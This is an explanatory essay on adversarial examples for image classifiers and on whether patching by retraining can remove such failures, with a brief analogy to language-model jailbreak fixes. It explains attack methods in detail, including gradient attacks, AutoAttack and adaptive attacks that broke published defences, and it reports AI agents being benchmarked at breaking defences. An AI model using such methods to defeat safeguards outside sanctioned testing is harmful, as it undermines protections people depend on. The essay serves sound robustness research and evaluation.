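# Small image perturbations as a best case for patching AI failures

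## Small image changes, the norm bound and repair by retraining

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. The standard case is a photograph whose colours have been shifted too slightly for anyone to notice. A model that recognised the original correctly gives the altered copy a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers described the effect in 2013 and have tried to train it out of their models since. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites a conservative estimate of more than 8,000 papers on the subject by 2024.

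The usual remedy is to find inputs that fool the model, train it on them with the right answers, and then look for more. Developers of chatbots and other general-purpose AI systems do much the same when users get their models to misbehave. Small image changes are about as fair a test of this remedy as anyone could arrange.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a program that takes in the numbers making up a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Researchers have done most of their work on CIFAR-10, a collection Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. It has 60,000 colour pictures, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, divided evenly among ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Each picture is 32 pixels square, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. ImageNet,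 the other standard collection, has full-sized photographs in a thousand classes. Classifiers usually take these in at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Some early experiments used MNIST, an easier collection of greyscale handwritten digits.

Modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. For each picture, the network produces a probability for every class, and the most probable class becomes the label. Training needs a measure of how bad an answer is, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 90% on a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.1; at 1%, it is about 4.6.

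The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a short way down its slope, then repeats with other pictures until the loss is low. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that one can use the same calculus to hold the parameters fixed and take the slopes with respect to the pixels. These slopes show whether slightly increasing each of the 3,072 colour values would raise or lower the loss. Someone who wants the network to fail nudges every value in the direction that raises the loss.

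### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used optimisation to search for the smallest change to a correctly classified picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They solved this problem approximately with a standard gradient-based method. Their networks included several small ones for MNIST digits, the ImageNet classifier AlexNet, and a very large network trained on YouTube images. For every picture they tried, on every network, they found a misclassified version that was hard to tell from the original by eye. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich". They called such inputs "adversarial examples".

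The digit experiments show that the networks were far more vulnerable to deliberate changes than to random noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to digits until people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. Deliberate changes less than a tenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%. Digits altered to fool one network also made a second, smaller network err 20.3% of the time, whereas somewhat larger random noise caused it no errors.

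A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the attack cheap. Their "fast gradient sign method" computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the parameters and J the loss. A simplified example shows why such a crude step can work. Suppose a network's score for a class is a weighted total of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Moving each value by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε × m × n. No value moves by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of values, and pictures have thousands of them. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted total, and other researchers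 have since offered rival explanations. With ε = 0.25, on a scale where black and white are 0 and 1, one digit classifier misread 89.4% of the attacked digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%. People read the altered digits without difficulty even though ε was a quarter of the full range, because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or paper.

### The bound

To study such attacks systematically, researchers needed a rule for how much an attacker may change an image. They chose to measure the size of a change with a single number, called a norm, and to cap that number at ε. The two most common norms are L∞ and L2. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so a cap on it limits how much each value can change but not how many can change. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

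Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around a few fixed settings from earlier papers. For CIFAR-10 these are L∞ with ε = 8/255 and L2 with ε = 0.5; for ImageNet, L∞ with ε = 4/255. Colour values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so an L∞ limit of 8/255 means that no value may move by more than 8 of its 255 steps. Under the CIFAR-10 L2 limit, an attacker could move one colour value by 127 steps, or all 3,072 values by a little over two steps each. Under the L∞ limit, an attacker could move all 3,072 by 8 steps, a change with an L2 size of about 1.74.

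Goodfellow and colleagues started with L∞ because an ordinary image file discards any difference smaller than one step in pixel value, so a sensible classifier should ignore differences that small too. A bound of eight steps is far too large for this argument to support. It is a convention, and Croce and colleagues justify such thresholds by arguing that the true label should stay the same for any change within them.

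The attack set is the collection of all altered inputs that the rule allows for a given original, and for the standard CIFAR-10 case one can count it. A colour value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, which gives 17 settings. With 3,072 values to set independently, the number of allowed versions of a single picture is

$$17^{3072} \approx 10^{3780}$$

This count is an upper bound, because values close to 0 or 255 have less room to change. In an entirely black picture, each value can only rise, which leaves nine possible settings per value and reduces the count to about 10^2931. On ImageNet, the cap on each change is half as large, but each image has 49 times as many values, so the count reaches roughly 10^143,640. These counts assume whole-number colour values. The usual mathematical definition also allows fractional values, which makes the set of possible images infinite.

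A picture belongs to the set if its largest pixel difference from the original image is within the bound, which is easy to check. Defenders therefore know exactly which pictures a model must withstand, but the set is too large to test exhaustively.

### Labels at no cost

Training and testing on altered images requires knowing the correct label for each one. The field gives every image in the attack set the label of its original. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to a learner that asks for labels on new points, except that the labels come from "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" instead of a person. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this label propagation in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, and observe that the rest of the space of possible images is hard to evaluate automatically.

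One hundred passes over the CIFAR-10 training pictures, with one new attack on each picture per pass, produce five million altered pictures. Nobody has to look at any of them, because the rule is that a picture altered within the bound keeps its original label. By the same rule, an attack succeeds if the altered picture stays inside the bound and the network labels it wrongly. The rule assumes that people would still give the altered picture its old label, but at a bound of 8/255 some pictures change so much that the old label no longer fits.

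### Average case and worst case

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Image classification is nearly solved by this measure. The best ordinary models in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. For N test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and a classifier f, it is

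$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

where the bracket equals 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum is what makes this demanding. A picture counts as a success only if all of its 10^3780 or so versions get the right label, and a single exception forfeits it. Since nobody can check them all, the published figure is the share of pictures that survived every attack tried. It can overstate the true value and cannot understate it. Croce and colleagues note that an exact calculation is intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer.

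Clean accuracy describes the average case, or how a model does on typical inputs, while robust accuracy brings in the worst case, or how it does on the most damaging input available. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Both measurements used the same parameters and test pictures.

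Even much more testing of the ordinary kind could miss the failures an attacker finds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up even one failure, so the tester could hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. But an attacker with a gradient to follow can find a failure that random sampling would almost never hit.

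Robust accuracy takes the worst case around each picture and then averages over pictures. Gilmer and colleagues point out that such a score does not guarantee performance in the worst case overall. At a robust accuracy of 70%, the attacker succeeds on 30 of every 100 pictures, and an attacker who can choose the picture will choose from those 30.

### A toy problem, and what it leaves out

An attacker does not have to keep image changes within a norm bound to fool a classifier. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the bounded problem began as a toy problem that was easy to score, in the hope that whatever solved it would also solve harder problems. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to set it up in 2014, co-wrote their paper. By 2018 a large literature was presenting defences against bounded changes as security research, which Gilmer and colleagues criticise throughout the paper.

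The paper found no compelling case of a real product or service whose attacker would need a change that nobody could detect. The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign, subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. According to the paper, a vandal could more easily knock the sign over, which always works and needs no knowledge of machine learning. The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most pictures it counts as a large change under any of these norms. The defences that did best on the bounded problem had essentially optimised the score directly, and their gains did not seem to carry over to attacks outside the bound.

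They also object that an attacker can submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier by lowering accuracy on such pictures, so a model can score higher on robustness but be less secure in use. Goodfellow dissented from this part in the paper itself. In his view, how much an error matters to security depends on how easily an attacker can find and repeat it, which a raw count of errors on ordinary pictures doesn't measure.

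All this supports the claim that withstanding bounded changes is not sufficient for robustness in the world. It is usually described as "necessary but not sufficient", a phrase that Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, credit to Gilmer and colleagues, whose paper mostly argues that it is not sufficient. The argument that it is necessary is that someone who can alter an image file freely can also alter it slightly, so a classifier that fails against slight alterations fails against that person too. Carlini and colleagues think it "almost certainly the case" that weakness inside the bound implies weakness under more realistic conditions.

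The argument assumes that the attacker controls the pixels. Mangal and colleagues defend the bound as a minimal requirement, but acknowledge the complaint that it is both too weak, because real attackers need not keep their changes small, and too strong, because many cannot set each colour value at will. Someone putting a sticker on a stop sign, for example, lacks that control. With that qualification, it is sound to treat failure inside the bound as evidence of trouble in harder settings, but success inside it would leave open whether those settings can be handled.

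### Patching

Patching here means finding failures, training the model not to repeat them, and searching again. Szegedy and colleagues tried this when they first reported adversarial examples. They kept a pool of the examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data. A small digit network trained this way made errors on under 1.2% of ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with a standard form of regularisation. The improvement appeared only when they attacked the network's internal layers as well as its input. They gave no figure for how well the patched network withstood new attacks.

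At each training step, Goodfellow and colleagues generated attacks against the current network and gave the loss on the attacked digits the same weight as the loss on the clean ones. Error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and error on clean digits also fell slightly. As a control, they trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size. Those networks still misread 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise. Training on typical disturbances therefore gave almost no protection against the worst ones.

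That was an encouraging start, with two reservations. When the retrained network misread an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The test attacks also came from the same one-step method as the training attacks, so 17.9% is the error under that one attack. It is weak evidence about the robust accuracy just defined, which allows the attacker to use any method.

The image problem offers nearly ideal conditions for patching. The attack set is exactly defined, gradients can be used to find failures, the correct labels are already known, and a program can immediately check whether the model has failed. Developers of language models lack most of these advantages. Rando and colleagues describe them adding filters or further training after each newly reported attack, although "harmful" output has no formal definition and any text might trigger it. Salvatore and colleagues call the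 image case a cautionary tale for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and suggest that good behaviour over all possible images and text may be even harder to secure. That is plausible, but it is an argument by analogy, and the two problems differ in more than difficulty. Failure on such a well-defined problem may therefore not show whether patching can make a general-purpose model reliable.

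## How failures inside the bound are found and checked

Developers need examples of failures to patch a classifier, and evaluators need to find the failures that remain after patching. Both can use the same search methods. Most of these methods assume a "white-box" attacker, who has the network's parameters and can compute how its loss responds to every pixel. This assumption suits a worst-case test, and developers always have this access to their own models.

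### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method takes a single full-sized step, using slopes measured at the original picture. But slopes change as the picture changes, and a direction that raised the loss at the start may lower it a few steps later. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and measures the slopes again after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right)$$

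Here $x^{(t)}$ is the picture after t steps, α is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which puts the picture back inside the bound. Under L∞ the projection is simple to compute. It moves any colour value more than ε from its original back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 255 to the nearest legal value. To push the network towards a particular label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) uses this targeted version with 20 steps, starting from the unaltered picture.

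A made-up picture with only two colour values, 120 and 200, shows the difference. With ε at 8 steps, the attacker can move the first value anywhere from 112 to 128 and the second from 192 to 208. Call the two changes a and b, and suppose that the network's score for the correct label exceeds its score for the only other label by

$$m(a,b) = 20 - 2a + b - \tfrac{1}{4}ab$$

The network is right as long as this lead is positive, and its loss rises as the lead shrinks. At the original picture, raising the first value reduces the lead, and so does lowering the second. The one-step attack therefore jumps to a = 8 and b = −8. There the lead is still 12, and the attack has failed. PGD with a step size of 3 takes a different route:

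| Step | Change to first value (a) | Change to second value (b) | Lead of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 13.25 |
| 2 | 6 | −6 | 11 |
| 3 | 8 | −3 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | −2 |

By the second step, the first value has risen enough to reverse the best direction for the second value, so PGD starts moving the second value the other way. The third step would put the first value 9 away from where it started, so the projection reduces that distance to 8. After six steps, the picture's values are 128 and 206, both within the bound, and the network mislabels it.

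Whether PGD finds a failure also depends on where it starts. A run that begins at a = −6 and b = −7 moves to a = −3 and b = −8 and stays there. With b at −8, the lead is 12 for every value of a, so its slope with respect to a is zero and a stops changing. The projection cancels every further change to b. Anyone who tried only this run would conclude that the picture was safe. Attackers therefore often run PGD several times from random points inside the bound and count the picture as a failure if any run succeeds.

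Computing each set of slopes takes one forward pass through the network, from the picture to the scores, and one backward pass, which traces the loss back to the pixels and takes roughly twice as much computation. The one-step attack needs one of each, plus a forward pass to check the result. PGD with 20 steps needs 20 of each, or 200,000 of each for the whole CIFAR-10 test set, which is little computation by the standards of machine learning. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports about 20 minutes on one graphics processor to evaluate a small network that took about six hours to train.

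### AutoAttack

The person running PGD chooses the step size, the number of steps and the loss, among other settings. Someone testing their own defence can easily choose badly and conclude that the model is robust when the attack was just weak. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove these choices. AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings on every model, and counts a picture as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

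Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. One raises the ordinary loss. The other uses the difference of logits ratio loss and makes nine runs, each aimed at a different wrong label, enough to cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10. This second loss divides one gap between the network's scores by another, so multiplying every score by a thousand leaves it unchanged. With the ordinary loss, very large scores can bring the probability of the correct label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the loss and its slopes to zero, and PGD has no slope to follow.

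FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest change that would flip the label, again with nine targets, and succeeds if that change fits inside the bound. Square Attack uses no slopes. It alters randomly chosen square patches, checks the network's scores, and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a wrong label, for up to 5,000 tries per picture.

Croce and Hein chose dissimilar attacks because two attacks with similar overall success rates may succeed on different pictures. They also complain that most authors had relied on PGD or something weaker. At 100 steps a run, the nine targeted APGD runs take 900 forward and backward passes for each picture, although testers can skip the remaining attacks on a picture once one has succeeded. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) describe the targeted runs as very effective but computationally demanding, and the untargeted ones as fast but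 less effective.

### Searches and proofs

Accuracy measured by searching for attacks is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an untried attack may still succeed. A lower bound needs a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a given picture alters the label the model gives it. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the proof alone would not be enough, because a network can provably give a picture the same wrong label under every allowed change.

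Interval bound propagation is one way to get a proof. The network receives a range for every colour value instead of a single picture, and each layer turns the ranges it receives into ranges for its outputs. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, the picture is safe. The method's weakness is that it treats the ranges as independent. In the two-pixel example, 2a can reduce the lead by up to 16, b by up to 8, and the last term by up to 16, so the method puts the worst possible lead at 20 − 40 = −20. No single picture produces all three maximum reductions, and the true worst lead is −4. If the lead had started at 30, the true worst case would be 6 and the picture would be safe, but the method would still give −10 and prove nothing. PGD would find no failure either, so the two methods together would leave the picture's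 status unsettled.

Brau and colleagues describe another method, which builds the proof into the network. Each layer is designed so that it cannot amplify a change by more than a known factor, the Lipschitz constant. If the factor is 1 under L∞, no change within 8/255 can move any score by more than 8/255. The classification therefore cannot change if the top score leads every other score by more than 16/255, about 0.063, and one forward pass is enough to check this. Such networks are difficult to train to classify well. Verifier programs can compute exact answers for ordinary networks, but their running time can grow exponentially with network size.

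*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares the leading certified methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, has the highest certified accuracy, at 40.39%. This is consistent with *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at this bound. The best network of a more conventional design was trained with Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT. It combines a loss based on interval bounds with one that trains the network to imitate, on attacked pictures, a teacher trained on attacks. The table compares these networks with the leading conventional entry on RobustBench, which has no certificate.

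| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | not given |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| AD-CERT's teacher | 73.55% | about 0% | 41.99% |
| Leading conventional RobustBench entry | 93.68% | none | 73.71% |

The AD-CERT network's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84%, the share of test pictures proved safe, and 36.69%, the share on which search found no failure. The two figures are even closer, at 35.3% and 35.4%, for an interval-trained network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). For the teacher, Melis and colleagues gave a leading verifier 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten test pictures, and it proved none of them safe. They therefore put the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero, so its true robust accuracy could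 be almost anywhere below 41.99%.

The figures of 40.39% and 73.71% belong to different networks, so they are not lower and upper limits on the same value. At this bound, anyone who requires a proof must accept a classifier that gets nearly half of ordinary pictures wrong. Most work on patching therefore relies on networks whose scores come only from searching for failures. Jung and Szyller note that one counterexample refutes a certificate but not a published robust accuracy, which already allows for some failures. To challenge that kind of score, someone has to attack the whole test set again and find more failures.

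### Hidden gradients

Whether the attacks on an image classifier are fully known depends on whether "attack" means a picture or a method of finding one. The bound defines which pictures an attacker may use but not how to find the harmful ones, and a defence can make those harder to find without removing any.

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives it. Values of 121 and 122 both become 128. Small changes make no difference to the output, so the slope is zero and PGD never moves, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Yet an attacker who lowers the value from 121 to 119 changes the rounded value from 128 to 112. The defence has turned a change of two steps into a change of 16, which may make the network more vulnerable than before. Carlini and colleagues warn in their 2019 guide to evaluation that an optimisation-based attack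 may fail even though the space of adversarial changes has not shrunk.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it by keeping it when classifying the picture but computing the slopes as if it were absent. This is an adaptive attack, which is designed against one particular defence using knowledge of how it works. AutoAttack includes Square Attack partly to guard against bad slopes, but AutoAttack uses the same settings for every defence.

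MeanSparse is the most instructive case because it started from a model that was already robust. Amini and colleagues took the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench, froze its parameters, and inserted a filter before each activation function. The filter replaces any value close to its channel's average with that average. They reasoned that small variations around the average carry little information about the image but give an attacker something to exploit. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, a record at the time, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

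Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the filter masks gradients, since a value that it flattens has zero slope. To check for this, they tested a small network with Square Attack, which doesn't use slopes, and the filter also improved accuracy there. They then wrote an adaptive attack that penalised any change the filter would erase. It reduced the small network's accuracy from 53.89% to 53.56%, still above the 51.56% of the same network without the filter. They concluded that most of the gain was real. But RobustBench now lists 73.10% as the best known figure for the large network with the filter, from APGD with substitute slopes for the filter. That is slightly below the 73.71% of the network without it. On another network, the filter appeared to raise accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the same kind of attack reduced it to 68.94%.

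MeanSparse was built on a robust network, so its adaptive score stayed high. The score of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", which Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published in 2024, could fall further. The defence feeds the network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, takes predictions from several internal layers, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which prevents any single layer or label from dominating. Unlike most strong defences, it needed no training on attacks. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered a blank picture to make the network answer "cat", the result had cat-like features, as happens with many robust models.

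Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its published code and attacked 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Its accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under ordinary PGD with 500 steps. They then replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that easier version, and tested the real defence on the resulting pictures, where its accuracy was 32.6%. Because the defence adds random noise, each slope calculation gives a different answer, so they averaged many calculations, which lowered accuracy to 27.5%. More steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%, and combining this attack with a second one gave 10.9%. At the highest settings, 400 steps with 100 calculations at each, attacking a single picture takes 40,000 forward and backward passes.

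A hundred pictures is a small sample, and Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger, unreleased versions for which the inventors had reported up to 72%. But a fall from 62% to 11% is unlikely to be due to chance. An existing test could have given early warning. It rebuilds the last layer of a network so that every picture has a failure nearby, then checks whether the attack finds it. The attack used in the original evaluation found only 60% of these failures.

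In the first version of the attackers' report, each stage of the attack also mistakenly measured the bound from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture, so the changes could grow to about ten times the allowed size. Fort found the bug. Experts got the check for whether a picture is inside the bound wrong until they wrote a separate program to do it, even though it takes only a few lines of code.

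### A randomised network in 2026

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported an even higher score in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026), again without training on attacks. The units in their network behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours towards a consistent state, and start from random states each time the network runs. Before learning the labels, the network learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages 20 slope calculations at each step. Its clean accuracy was 86.81%.

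Habibi and colleagues looked for signs of hidden gradients, and some of their results are reassuring. Accuracy under PGD fell from 79.80% at 10 steps to 76.10% at 100. Square Attack was weaker than the gradient-based attacks, as expected when gradients are informative. But when the team generated attacks on a separate ResNet-50, a standard network design, and tested the oscillator network on the altered pictures, it got only 70.59% right. These attacks never used the oscillator network's gradients, yet they did more damage than attacks with full access to it. This suggests that the direct attacks were missing failures.

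Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the score further. Their own evidence puts the upper bound nearer 71% than 77%, below the best adversarially trained networks. The network's robustness also depends on a specific design choice. When they gave each oscillator four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. The published tests do not settle whether the two-dimensional version resists attacks in a way the four-dimensional one cannot, or whether its failures are much harder to find.

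### Automating the search for an attack

If attacks were fully understood, a program could routinely write one for each new defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents could do this. It used 51 implementations of published defences, most of them in their creators' untidy research code, and 24 from a self-study course that rewrites known defences to be easy to analyse. The agent received the code and 1,000 pictures and had to return altered versions within the bound. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures was less than half its accuracy on the originals.

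The best agent on the research code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course versions, or 75%, but only 13% of the defences in research code. Carlini, Rando and colleagues also recorded how far the 3.7 agent got with each of the 51. It got 31 running in a usable form and computed slopes for 22. The one-step attack worked on 13, and PGD on 11. Once the one-step attack worked, extending it to PGD was nearly always straightforward. Most failures came earlier, in making old software run or in computing useful slopes.

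Those scores date from early 2025, and AI agents have become far better at software work since, so they are a better guide to what the work involves than to what an agent could do today. Much of it is ordinary engineering, which better agents should increasingly handle. The rest is diagnosis: noticing that the slopes are misleading and working out what to use instead. Zhang and colleagues argue that even this no longer takes new research ideas, and that it is enough to apply known techniques rigorously until either the defence breaks or the attacker runs out of things to try. Running out of things to try still doesn't prove that the defence is robust.

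How much a stronger search than AutoAttack lowers robust accuracy depends on the model. RobustBench lists results from such a search for eleven networks trained on attacks in the usual way, and the largest drop is 0.13 percentage points. For defences with unusual parts, the drop can be large. One that passes the picture through a simulated physical system fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and another with an unusual activation function fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Developers who patch an ordinary classifier can therefore be fairly confident that they are measuring the failures that remain. With a new kind of defence, they still know exactly which pictures the bound allows, but the score isn't very informative until somebody works out the strongest attack.

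## Adversarial training as a patching loop

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks generated against its current state. Goodfellow and colleagues had done this with one-step attacks on digit classifiers. Three years later, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) replaced the single step with PGD and defined exactly what the training should achieve. Versions of this method are still the usual way to make an image classifier robust.

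### The min–max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on pictures small. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter each picture first:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

As before, θ stands for the parameters, J for the loss, x for a picture and y for its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of labelled pictures, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that source, and δ is the attacker's change, which must stay within the bound ε. Developers have only a finite training set, so they average over its pictures instead.

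For a fixed network, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change to a picture can cause. The attacker tries to find that change, and the developer handles the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep these worst losses small on average. The formula covers every change within the bound, however it is found, which Mądry and colleagues contrast with "defending only against specific known attacks". If the worst loss for a picture is below 0.69, the correct label has a probability above one half under every allowed change, so no attack within the bound can work on that picture.

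PGD only estimates the inner maximum. To see how good the estimate was, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but the losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

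Danskin's theorem gives a way to handle the outer problem for smooth functions, even though every change to the parameters also changes which altered picture is the worst. The developer can treat the current worst picture as an ordinary training picture, and a small step down its loss will also lower the maximum. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily in the experiments.

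### One training step

The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Take a batch of training pictures, typically 128, with their labels.
2. Give each picture a random change within the bound.
3. Run PGD from there against the current parameters, for example ten steps of 2/255 each.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, using the original labels, and move the parameters a short way down its slopes.
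5. Throw the attacked pictures away and take the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10. Their network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design trained normally, and classified 45.8% of pictures correctly under PGD with 20 steps. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings as 200 passes over the training set in batches of 128, or about 78,000 updates and ten million attacked pictures. The paper also reports that the procedure is surprisingly sensitive to routine settings. A slight change in weight decay, which discourages large parameters, could lower robust accuracy by more than seven percentage points.

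### Why old attacks are not enough

Generating a stock of attacks once and training on it repeatedly would take much less computation. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024), which calls this method "a never-ending defense", reports that the retrained model resisted about 90% of the attacks in the stock, but that new ones were easy to generate against it.

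Repeating the exercise a few times may not help either. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single changes that each fool a network on most pictures. In one experiment, such a change fooled the original network on 93.7% of pictures. The researchers then computed a pool of ten changes and trained the network for five more passes, adding a change from the pool to about half the pictures. A new change computed against the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2% of pictures. After a second round with a new pool, the figure was 80.0%.

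Results from Mądry and colleagues suggest why a stock of old attacks stops being useful for training. Their robust network got 86.0% right on seven-step PGD attacks computed against an ordinarily trained copy, hardly worse than on unaltered pictures. The same attack computed against the robust network itself reduced accuracy to 50.0%. Attacks made for an earlier version of a network soon stop fooling it, so the loss on them is small and training on them changes little. The remaining failures are elsewhere in the attack set. *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning* (2017) adds that each round of small-change attacks exposes only a tiny part of the space that the classifier gets wrong, so retraining would take a huge number of rounds. Adversarial training can run that many because each round is very small.

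### Collapse under one-step training

Most of the computation goes into PGD, so a one-step attack would reduce the computation per round further. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step attacks of the full size, starting from the unaltered picture. Its final accuracy was 85.18% on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. The network had been reasonably robust earlier in training, but lost all its robustness within a couple of passes through the data. They named this "catastrophic overfitting". It differs from robust overfitting, a gradual decline that occurs even when the training attack is PGD.

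In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) examined the event more closely. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass, while the network still resisted the one-step attack. Pan saved the network every 25 batches and found that the main drop took only 75 batches, during which clean accuracy rose. Pan also moved the parameters in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. This changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but destroyed about 70% of the robustness. Training follows the slope of the loss, and the loss was almost flat along this line, so there was little to push the network back toward robustness.

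Researchers disagree about the cause. Wong and colleagues point out that a full step from the original picture moves each colour value by exactly ε or not at all, so the network never trains on the values in between, where PGD tends to find failures after a collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the collapse to the single step's assumption that the slopes stay the same across the whole bound. That assumption was false in the two-value example of the previous section. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) notes that a network can also take a shortcut by learning to recognise how the attack was made, because the attack uses the correct label to choose its direction. The network may then classify attacked pictures better than clean ones.

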